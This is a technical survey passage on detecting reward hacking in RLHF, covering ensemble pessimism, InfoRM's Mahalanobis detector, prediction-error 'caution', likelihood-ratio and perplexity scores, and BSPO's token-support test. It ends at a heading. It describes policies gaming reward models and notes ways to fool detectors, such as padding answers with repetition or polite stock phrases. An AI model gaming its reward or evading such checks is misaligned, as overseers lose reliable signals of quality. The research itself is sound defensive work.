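The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by a factor proportional to e^(−r/τ), which shifts weight toward low rewards. R_τ approaches the mean as τ grows, because the penalty for changing p increases, and approaches the minimum as τ goes to zero, because the penalty disappears. If p is normal, R_τ is exactly μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

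For the gibberish in the table, R_τ is 1.76 at τ = 10, 0.07 at τ = 1 and −0.89 at τ = 0.1. λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1, but the uncertainty-weighted rule gave −1.5, which is lower than any of the three models' rewards. The rule penalizes the gibberish too heavily because it assumes the rewards are normally distributed, and two high rewards with one very low one don't fit that assumption. For the padded answer, R_τ stays between 2.8 and 3.0 at every τ, so the derivation doesn't help with errors that all the models share.

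Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, though they acknowledge the two need not match. Developers would then have no λ to tune on examples of reward hacking. The result would also depend more on the variance estimate, which is poor in small ensembles. With five models and normally distributed rewards, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the uncertainty-weighted rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low reward when τ is small.

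Uncertainty alone is not a reason to lower a response's reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with no adversary, and for a normal distribution it gives μ + σ²/(2τ), which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The reason to subtract a penalty for uncertainty is that optimization searches for responses that the reward model overrates. Their argument is mathematical, and the main text has no experiments comparing their suggested value of λ with a tuned one.

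### When disagreement is informative

Coste and others found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and others reached a similar conclusion for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but noted that ensemble members can make the same mistakes. The subtitle of their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding?*, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and others also found that the minimum can work worse than the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

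Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement predicts quality. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold reward model, then compared the models' disagreement on each response with its gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial policy and −0.70 on responses from their adversarial search. They conclude that large disagreements are a useful warning, but that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

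The adversarial responses came from a search for cases where two reward models disagree strongly. The second correlation therefore doesn't show how an ensemble would do on the output of an ordinary over-optimized policy, which is trained on one model's score or on the combined score. If the ensemble supplies the reward, training favors responses that its members overrate together, and disagreement can't reveal those.

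### Uncertainty in the last layer

Training and running several large reward models is expensive. One cheaper option is to share a frozen network and train several scoring layers on top of it. Another is to keep one scoring layer and estimate how uncertain its weights are. If the reward is wᵀz, where z is the vector of features and the weights w have covariance S, then the variance of the reward is

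σ²(x, y) = zᵀ S z

The variance is high when the comparisons provided little information about a response's features. The developer can subtract the variance from the reward, as with an ensemble. This takes one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication, and it needs no outliers. But it covers only the uncertainty in the scoring layer. If the network gives a strange response the same features as a normal one, the variance will be low.

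### Distance in a compressed representation

The expression zᵀSz has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from those of normal data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses this distance to detect reward hacking, but first changes how the reward model learns its features.

Its reward model, InfoRM, has a bottleneck. An encoder turns each prompt and response into a mean m and a standard deviation s for every feature, and training draws the feature at random from the corresponding normal distribution. A small network g then computes the reward from the features z. With N(0, I) for standard normal noise and κ for the weight of the bottleneck, the loss for one comparison is

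−log σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + κ [KL(p(z | x, y_w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(z | x, y_l) ‖ N(0, I))]

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes the information that features carry. For a single feature, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²), which is zero when the feature is pure noise (m = 0 and s = 1). A feature with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3. Training therefore favors keeping a feature only if it improves the prediction of annotators' choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

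InfoRM's bottleneck can't separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If length predicts the annotators' choices, training favors keeping information about length. In the experiments, however, policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, so the compression seems to have weakened the preference for length.

To build the detector, a developer runs responses from the initial policy through InfoRM and computes the mean and covariance of their features. The OOD score of a new response is the Mahalanobis distance D of its features from that mean.

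If the initial policy's features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, so the detector's threshold can be set without any outliers. With ten features, D² averages 10 on the initial policy's responses and exceeds 23.2 on only 1% of them, so the detector could flag everything above 23.2. The share of a policy's responses that exceed the threshold then measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted.

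GPT-4 labeled the examples of reward hacking used to test the detector. Its instructions listed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. The main tests covered policies based on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three sets of prompts. In each case, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked lay much farther from the initial policy's responses than the trained policy's other responses did. With a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses was low early in training and later rose sharply.

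The detector depended on both the choice of distance and the compressed features. In one comparison, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under ordinary Euclidean distance, and cosine distance didn't separate them either. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a developer who already has a reward model can't expect to add this detector without retraining.

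The main text presents the detection results as plots, without an AUROC or a miss rate, so they're hard to compare with other detectors' results. GPT-4 also checked for known symptoms, so it might have labeled a new kind of exploit as normal. In that case, the plots wouldn't show whether the detector caught it.

A developer can also subtract γD from the reward during policy training, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-4 compared responses from a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and this distance penalty with responses from other methods. The table shows how often the policy's responses won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

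| Opponent | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% | 10.9% | 65.8% | 6.4% |
| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% | 9.6% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 50.3% | 15.9% | 56.5% | 10.8% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
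| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |

Adding the distance penalty to plain InfoRM made little difference on helpfulness prompts but a clearer difference on harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common. Much of the advantage over ensembles therefore comes from how InfoRM learns its features rather than from detecting unusual responses.

An appendix connects the penalty to pessimism about the reward. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the features, and the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones. Then the lowest reward a response can get from any weights in the ellipsoid is its estimated reward minus a multiple of D. The proof assumes that the responses in the preference data came from the initial policy. In the main experiments, they came from Anthropic's existing preference datasets, while the initial policies were trained on separate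 conversations. So D measures the distance from the initial policy's responses, which may differ from the ones annotators compared.

### Prediction error as a warning

Another way to measure familiarity is to train a second network to imitate part of the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this method caution. They keep the reward model frozen and take its hidden state after the tenth layer, T(x, y), as the target. A lighter network P learns to predict that hidden state on typical responses. On unusual responses the prediction tends to be worse, so they subtract the squared error from the reward:

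R_caution(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The idea comes from reinforcement learning methods that encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where its predictions are poor. In one of these methods, random network distillation, the prediction target is the output of a network with fixed random weights. Caution reverses the sign of the reward, so unfamiliar responses get lower scores.

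Yu and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified setting. Typical responses vary only along certain directions in feature space, and true quality depends only on those directions. The learned reward is correct along them but can be arbitrarily wrong along all others. For example, let true quality be a and the learned reward a + 2b, where b is close to zero for typical responses. An ordinary response with a = 1 and b = 0 gets a reward of 1, while an odd one with a = 0.5 and b = 1 gets 2.5. Here, the prediction error reflects the size of b. Subtracting 3|b| lowers the odd response's score to −0.5, so the ordinary response scores higher. The proof doesn't cover the difficult case, where an unfamiliar feature makes a response better, because it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on such features.

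They tested caution with best-of-N on problems that have a known correct answer, so they needed no gold reward model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and the OpenAssistant reward model, which LeVine and colleagues also studied, scored them. They trained the predictor on the Llama model's own answers to training problems from GSM8K (grade-school math). They did not train it on the two other test sets, MATH-500 (harder math) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

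| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward and error | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Error alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered all the accuracy that the reward model lost at large N. Yu and colleagues say accuracy rises steadily with N, but their figures show a small drop from 82.6% to 81.1%.

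Predicting the reward model's features worked much better than predicting random ones. In a separate GSM8K comparison at N = 512, the reward model alone reached 71.2% accuracy. With the reward and prediction error on the same scale and a weight of 0.8 on the error, caution reached 81.0% and random network distillation reached 74.9%. At its best N, random network distillation did not beat the reward model alone at any weight. The reward model's features are probably more useful because they capture properties of the response that affect its reward.

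More accurate predictors weren't better at detecting unusual responses. Predictors with the reward model's architecture had about half the error of simpler ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler designs. Yu and colleagues think the stronger predictors also learned to predict the features of unusual responses. This complicates the claim that the method needs no information about outliers. A developer can train the predictor on typical responses alone, but can't tell from its error on them which design will best detect unusual ones. To choose the design or the weight λ by its results, the developer needs responses of known quality.

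The typical responses came from the policy rather than from the reward model's preference data, so caution, like InfoRM's detector, measures how far a response is from the policy's typical output. This is reasonable for best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a fixed predictor could penalize improvements as well as exploits. Yu and colleagues didn't test that case.

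### Why familiarity sometimes beat the reward

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the response with the lowest prediction error worked better than any method that used the reward. When choosing among 512 responses on BigBench-Hard, adding the reward to the error score lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than those it was trained on. Selecting from 512 responses then mostly finds the ones that display those signs.

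The error score may have succeeded partly by penalizing responses in the wrong format. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that the error score at least filters out responses that ignore it. In one GSM8K example, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. A detector that mainly recognizes the expected format can raise accuracy on such tests even if it can't tell good reasoning from bad. Conversations usually have no required format, so familiarity may be a weaker sign of quality there.

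The BigBench-Hard result also reflects the reward model's weakness more than the detector's strength. The predictor was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems, so it was ranking responses to different tasks by how predictable their features were. Even this rough measure beat a reward model whose choices were right 1.7% of the time. On GSM8K, where the reward model was more useful, combining its score with the prediction error worked slightly better than using the error alone. How much weight to give each score therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the task, which developers can't determine from how familiar the responses are.

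## Can a language model's likelihoods replace outlier data?

Feature distances and prediction errors measure familiarity indirectly, while a language model can estimate the probability of a text directly. The ideal detector also requires the text's probability among outliers, p_out. A pretrained language model can estimate p_out without collected outliers. It was trained on news, code, recipes, forum arguments and much else, so its likelihoods describe written language in general.

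To estimate p_in, the probability among normal data, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the same model on normal text. Write p_pre for the likelihood under the pretrained model and p_ft for the likelihood under the fine-tuned copy. The OOD score is

S(x) = log [p_pre(x) / p_ft(x)]

A high score means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or hardly more probable.

The pretrained model has probably read some text like the normal data too, but this doesn't spoil the ranking. Suppose a share a of the pretraining text follows p_in and the rest follows some other distribution, p_other. Then p_pre(x) = a p_in(x) + (1 − a) p_other(x), and dividing by p_in(x) gives

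p_pre(x) / p_in(x) = a + (1 − a) p_other(x) / p_in(x)

This ranks texts in the same order as p_other/p_in. The method therefore assumes that outliers resemble the rest of the pretraining text. That is much more realistic than assuming they resemble random strings, but over-optimized responses may not resemble ordinary web text either.

### Four scores for one sentence

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on recipes and then scores the line "Simmer the lentils until tender". Here are invented probabilities, with each word counted as one token:

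| | Simmer | the | lentils | until | tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pretrained model | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

For comparison, the fine-tuned model gives the four words of an outlier, "Thank you so much", probabilities of 0.01, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9. The pretrained model gives "Thank" 0.03 and the other three words the same probabilities as the fine-tuned model. The table shows four ways to turn these numbers into a score.

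| Score | Recipe line | "Thank you so much" | Which looks more like an outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood, fine-tuned | −9.21 | −6.32 | Recipe line |
| Average per token, fine-tuned | −1.84 | −1.58 | Recipe line |
| Lowest token probability, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.01 | "Thank you so much" |
| log (p_pre / p_ft) | −6.21 | 1.10 | "Thank you so much" |

The total is wrong partly because the recipe line is longer. The effect of length can be extreme. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraph-length film reviews from IMDB, then tried to detect reviews from SST-2, which are one or two sentences long. The AUROC was close to zero when they used the total log-likelihood, because almost every short review had a higher total than the long ones. Using the average per token raised the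 AUROC to 96.9%.

Averaging corrects for length but not for common phrasing. After "Thank you", the next words are easy to predict whatever data the model was trained on, so the average is high. The ratio removes this effect because both models predict the phrase equally well.

Averaging can also hide a single very strange token. Suppose a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of one in a million. The average log-probability is −0.82, compared with −0.69 without the strange token. A response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.44 has the same average but no strange token. The lowest token probability separates the two responses easily, but it tends to be lower for longer responses, even normal ones. If each normal token has a 1% chance of falling below some threshold, a normal response of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one that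 does (treating the tokens as independent).

A strange token doesn't always raise the likelihood-ratio score. If the pretrained model gives the token a probability of one in a thousand and the other model gives it one in a million, the token adds 6.9 to the score. If both models give it one in a million, it adds nothing.

### Testing the ratio

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open language models from 2023. An earlier team had tried it with GPT-2 and found it worse than a detector based on learned features, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models would change the result. They fine-tuned each model on normal text with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

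The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column shows the best competing method that also used no outliers.

| Normal text | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
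| User requests (CLINC150) | Requests of unknown types | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Enron emails | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% | – |
| Text messages | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% | – |

The ratio beats plain likelihood in every row but the last. Its advantage over other detectors is much smaller. On newsgroup posts, distances between the features of an older pretrained model already worked almost perfectly. On CLINC150, the best competitor did clearly better than the ratio, but it used labels for the type of each normal request, and preference data don't have such labels.

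Some of the log ratio's success on newsgroup posts may be due to length. The ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long normal post can get a very low OOD score, while a short text's score stays near zero whether the text is normal or not. Length can't explain all of the success, though, because the ratio also separated the posts from the long IMDB reviews.

The pretrained model was a poor replacement for outlier data in detecting spam text messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and misspelled words are improbable under both models. Plain likelihood catches them, but their low probabilities largely cancel out in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the ratio assumes outliers are natural language and this spam isn't. A larger model didn't help, since the 13-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of only 81.0%, compared with 86.6% for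 the smaller version. When the researchers fine-tuned the model that stands for p_out on actual spam, the smaller version's AUROC rose to 100.0%.

None of these tests involved a reward model. In the closest one, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on math, answered math questions as the normal data and questions from other fields as outliers. A version fine-tuned on law did the same with legal questions as the normal data. Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio for the question alone, the answer alone, both together, and the answer given the question. The last is the natural choice for a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt. With everyday physical-reasoning questions as outliers, that ratio had an AUROC of 98.8% for the math model and 0.5% for the law model. The ratio for the answer alone was more dependable, with AUROCs from 61% to 99% across the six combinations in the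 main results.

Zhang and colleagues write that it is hard to tell by intuition which version will work best. A developer would have to test them on outliers to find out.

The method needs only normal text for fine-tuning and the token probabilities from both models. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that running two models takes too much compute and that the method assumes the base model covers all anomalies. The extra compute matters less in RLHF, where developers usually run a second language model anyway to compute the KL penalty, but the spam results support the second objection.

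### Style, meaning and repetition

A developer could skip the ratio and use only the fine-tuned model's average log-probability per token. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of that average. A text whose tokens all have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and less predictable texts have a higher perplexity.

Arora and colleagues found that how well perplexity detects outliers depends on what has changed in the text. They distinguish semantic features, which are related to the label a classifier is trying to predict, from background features, which are not. In film reviews labeled by sentiment, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background one. They compared perplexity with a classifier's maximum softmax probability. They also trained a simple classifier on word counts from both the normal texts and the actual outliers,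 to estimate what a detector could achieve with outlier data. The table gives AUROC for some of their tests.

| Normal text | Outliers | Main change | Perplexity | Max. softmax | Trained on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | 99.8% |
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Wikipedia, ten others | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% | 99.6% |
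| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with a phrase repeated five times | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that differ by an antonym | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% |

Perplexity was the better detector on 11 of 12 pairs of ordinary datasets with a background shift, but the worse one on both ordinary pairs with a semantic shift. It can miss a semantic shift because it is based on an average over the whole text. That average hardly changes when an annotator turns praise into criticism by changing a few words, as in the edited film reviews.

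Reward models don't have classes, but a similar distinction applies to responses. Perplexity should be fairly good at detecting when a policy has moved to a new topic or style, but it is likely to miss a fluent, familiar-looking answer that contains one wrong number. It can also flag harmless changes. In the first row, perplexity separated the Yelp reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly, even though the sentiment classifier was about as accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) as on the film reviews (93.8%).

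Repetition is a more serious weakness. In the fifth row, the outliers contain "and true is true" five times in a row, and by perplexity they look more normal than the normal texts. This happens because a language model can easily predict a phrase that has already appeared. If a response has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.2, its average log-probability is −1.61. Adding 20 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.9, raises the average to −0.86, so the response looks much more familiar. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to fool such a detector. Over-optimization could have the same effect without an attacker, since Bukharin and colleagues found a reward model that gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt.

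The classifier trained on outliers easily detected repetition, even though it used only word counts. It was trained on examples of exactly these outliers, so its result is an upper estimate of what outlier data can do. Still, the difference between 19.6% and 100.0% is large, and anyone would notice the repetition at a glance.

### When a model scores its own output

Perplexity does even worse when a model scores text it wrote itself. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this on summarization and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained a summarizer on BBC articles, gave it texts from other sources, and used the perplexity of its summaries to judge whether each text was unfamiliar.

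The AUROC was 80% to 91% for forum posts and conversations, 66.5% for articles from a mix of news publishers, and 42.4% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A translation model trained on English–French sentence pairs did no better, with AUROCs from 34.3% to 65.7% on nine sets of outliers and below 50% on six of them.

A language model usually generates text by selecting words to which it assigns high probability, so its output can have a high likelihood even when the input is unlike its training data. A common failure of the BBC summarizer was to summarize CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that may be very probable under the model but is useless as a summary.

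Hofmann and colleagues later repeated the summarization test and got almost the same AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 41.7%. They also tried entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, regardless of which token it then chooses. Using entropy raised the AUROC to 59.8%, still close to chance.

### Using features instead of likelihoods

Ren and colleagues had more success with the model's internal features. They averaged the features over all the tokens of a summary and computed two squared Mahalanobis distances. One was the distance to reference summaries of BBC articles. The other was the distance to summaries that the same model wrote for documents from C4, a broad collection of web text. The OOD score is the difference:

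D²(BBC) − D²(web)

The squared distance equals −2 times the logarithm of a Gaussian density, plus a constant. The score is therefore another likelihood ratio, with features in place of words and web text as p_out. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it had an AUROC of 95.8%. Ren and colleagues fit the background to 10,000 web documents. These are easy to obtain, but they are still extra data that stands in for outliers.

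These results aren't fully settled. Ren and colleagues reported 94.4% for the CNN and Daily Mail articles using only the distance to BBC summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues reported 62.7% for the same kind of score. The two papers do agree closely on perplexity.

Averaging token features can hide outliers, just as averaging token probabilities can. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token sequences in which each token has two features. In a normal sequence, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an outlier, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both sequences average to (0, 0), so no detector can distinguish between them from the average alone.

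Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, each token's weight is proportional to e^(β w·z), where z is the token's features and β here sets how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the normal tokens have w·z of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. For the outlier, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0, and the detector can use this difference to identify the outlier. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and with enough directions the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

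On the model's own summaries, AP-OOD accepted an average of 16% of outliers from four sources, compared with 63% for perplexity, when both were set to accept 95% of normal summaries. This is evidence that token-level information helps when the detector uses features, but not that the lowest token probability would work equally well. AP-OOD needs no outliers for training, though developers who have some can add them.

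Pretraining can also supply useful features without fine-tuning. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared a Mahalanobis distance with a more complicated detector on 59 combinations of models and tasks. They left the pretrained models unchanged and fitted both detectors to unlabeled normal data. As the models grew larger, both detectors improved and came to perform almost equally well.

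But informative features don't guarantee a useful score. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several distance scores computed from the internal states of small language models. One of them detected spam with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% when the comparison included only normal messages and spam of similar length. Most of the apparent success had come from differences in length or in which messages remained in the comparison.

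Another score ranked hateful posts as more normal than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 44.4%. The features were informative, because a classifier trained on labeled examples of the same features reached 64.4%. The hateful posts were centered farther from the normal reference point but were less spread out. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of its center plus its spread. For example, a normal group centered at the reference point with a spread of 9 has an average of 9. A group centered one unit away with a spread of 4 has an average of 5, so most of its members may look more normal than the normal ones.

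A policy that has settled on a single exploit could produce a tight group like this, although Saghir didn't test any such policies. Reversing the score would fix the ranking, but a developer would only know to reverse it after checking it against labeled outliers. The problem also isn't universal, since the same score ranked spam and jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) in the right direction.

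### Which model's likelihood?

A developer who wants to use likelihoods in RLHF has at least three language models to choose from: the policy, its reference model, and a model fitted to the responses in the preference data.

The policy is the worst model for computing likelihoods, because it assigns a high likelihood to any exploit it has learned. The summarizer that scored its own output had a milder form of this problem.

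The reference model is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard KL penalty already uses its likelihoods. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the penalty is proportional to the average of

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over the policy's responses. This is a likelihood ratio, but it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The preference data may have come from somewhere else, such as a public dataset with responses from 21 different models. In that case, a response can be improbable under the reference model and familiar to the reward model, or the other way round.

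Only a model fitted to the responses in the preference data, both preferred and rejected, directly describes what the reward model learned from. The next-token distribution of those responses is the behavior distribution, written β from here on. In this invented example, the policy has learned to begin its answers with either a bullet point or an emoji:

| First token | Policy | Reference model | Behavior distribution | log (policy / reference) |
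|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet point | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Emoji | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.5 |

The KL penalty is largest for bullet points because the reference model rarely used them, although annotators compared many answers that began with them. The penalty is much smaller for the emoji, which annotators almost never saw. A detector based on β would correctly flag the emoji.

Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data, so developers fit β by fine-tuning a pretrained model. The fine-tuned model may still give fairly high probabilities to text that is common on the web but absent from the comparisons. Dividing by the pretrained model's likelihood is one way to correct for this, and it gives the score log [p_pre(y | x) / β(y | x)].

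That ratio can miss a strange passage in a response that also contains stock phrases, because fine-tuning on an assistant's responses makes the usual assistant phrases more probable. If "I hope this helps!" is 100 times as likely under β as under the pretrained model, each phrase of this kind lowers the OOD score by 4.6. If a strange passage raises the score by 20, five different stock phrases would lower it by 23, and the response as a whole would look normal. A policy could therefore hide its exploits from the ratio by padding its answers with polite phrases. Dai and colleagues avoid this offsetting because they check each token's probability under β separately.

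## How does the next-token support test work, and how well?

Dai and colleagues' test flags a response if any of its tokens has near-zero probability under the behavior distribution β. The test is the detection part of their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which also changes how policy training treats the flagged tokens.

Dai and colleagues describe writing a response as a series of choices. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a is the next token, and β(a | s) is the probability of that token in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if β(a | s) > 0, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. In practice, they replace the zero with a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

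Suppose the four tokens of a short response have behavior probabilities of 0.4, 0.02, 0.00003 and 0.6. The response is unsupported because the third probability is below 10⁻⁴, even though the other three are well above it. A response whose four tokens each have a probability of 0.00015 is supported, although as a whole it is about 280 million times less likely than the first. Ranking by total likelihood would therefore place the unsupported response above the supported one.

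Dai and colleagues expect a single unfamiliar token to matter because a language model chooses each token based on the previous ones. Everything after the unfamiliar token then has an unfamiliar context, where they expect the reward model's errors to accumulate. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a similar problem in a much simpler language model, which predicts each word from counts of five-word phrases. When the model could also draw words at random, its text turned into nonsense as soon as it drew a word that had never followed the preceding ones, because it then had no useful counts for predicting the next word. Large neural networks cope much better with odd contexts, and a reward model may judge a good answer correctly despite a typo, so the idea needs testing on reward models.

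### Fitting β

To estimate β, the developer needs a model that can generalize from similar contexts, and a pretrained language model is an obvious choice. Counting tokens in the preference data would not give a usable estimate. Dai and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on 30,000 comparisons, or about 60,000 responses. A few words into a response, the exact text so far usually appears nowhere else in the dataset, so the counts would support only the one token that came next. A new prompt would have no counts at all.

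ScoreLM, the reward model in BSPO, keeps the language model's next-token layer and adds the scoring layer beside it. Both layers use the same internal features. The loss has two parts:

−E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))] − α E[log β(a_t | s_t)]

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over comparisons. The second is the standard next-token prediction loss, averaged over the text of the preference data and multiplied by a weight α of 0.01. If the average preference loss is 0.20 and the average next-token loss is 2, the total is 0.22, so learning to score responses remains the main task. After training, a single pass through the network gives both the reward and the behavior probability of every token.

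ScoreLM ranked held-out responses about as accurately as standard reward models at all three sizes tested, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues suggest that the second part of the loss also helps the reward model generalize by preserving the network's knowledge of language. But the accuracy comparisons only evaluate the rewards, so they don't show how well β describes the preference data, or whether a language model fine-tuned only to do that would be a better detector. The policy was also larger than any of these reward models, at 7 billion parameters, and a small model may assign low probability to some of a larger model's good wording.

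### Why the threshold isn't zero

The condition β(a | s) > 0 excludes no tokens when a neural language model estimates β, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Training also discourages probabilities very close to zero, because the loss on a token that occurs is −log β(a | s), which grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero.

Hewitt and colleagues describe this as a mixture of two distributions:

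p(a | s) = λ p*(a | s) + (1 − λ) q(a | s)

Here p* is the true distribution, q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. A token that never follows s in real text has p* = 0, but the model gives it a probability of about (1 − λ)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With λ = 0.99 and V = 50,000, this is 2 × 10⁻⁷. A threshold well below that value accepts all such tokens. Raising it well above that value rejects them, but a high threshold also rejects real but rare continuations.

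Dai and colleagues tried five thresholds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷. Training worked well at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, so the exact value mattered little over a hundredfold range in this experiment. The policy improved more slowly at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. They suggest that the highest threshold rejects some familiar tokens and the lowest lets some unfamiliar ones through. This fits the mixture above, where only the 10⁻⁷ threshold is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. But they judged the thresholds by the rewards during training and didn't measure how many tokens each one classified correctly, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

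Using the same threshold at every position in the response may be a bigger problem. Hewitt and colleagues examined the same rule, under the name ε-sampling, as a way to stop language models from writing very improbable words. They found that it rejects too many words where many continuations are plausible. After "The", for example, a common alternative rule let GPT-2 choose from over ten thousand words. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ cannot accept that many, because ten thousand probabilities above 10⁻⁴ would add up to more than one.

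Their remedy is to lower the threshold when the next token is hard to predict:

η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−h))

where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Suppose 20,000 tokens are equally likely, so each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the fixed rule rejects every one of them. Since e^(−h) is 1/20,000 in this case, the adjusted threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and all of them pass. Real positions are rarely this open, but a response has a wide choice of words when it starts a sentence or invents a name, and BSPO's fixed threshold is most likely to cause false alarms there. Hewitt and colleagues tested the adjusted rule on text generation, and its value for OOD detection is an open question.

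### Checking the test against a gold model

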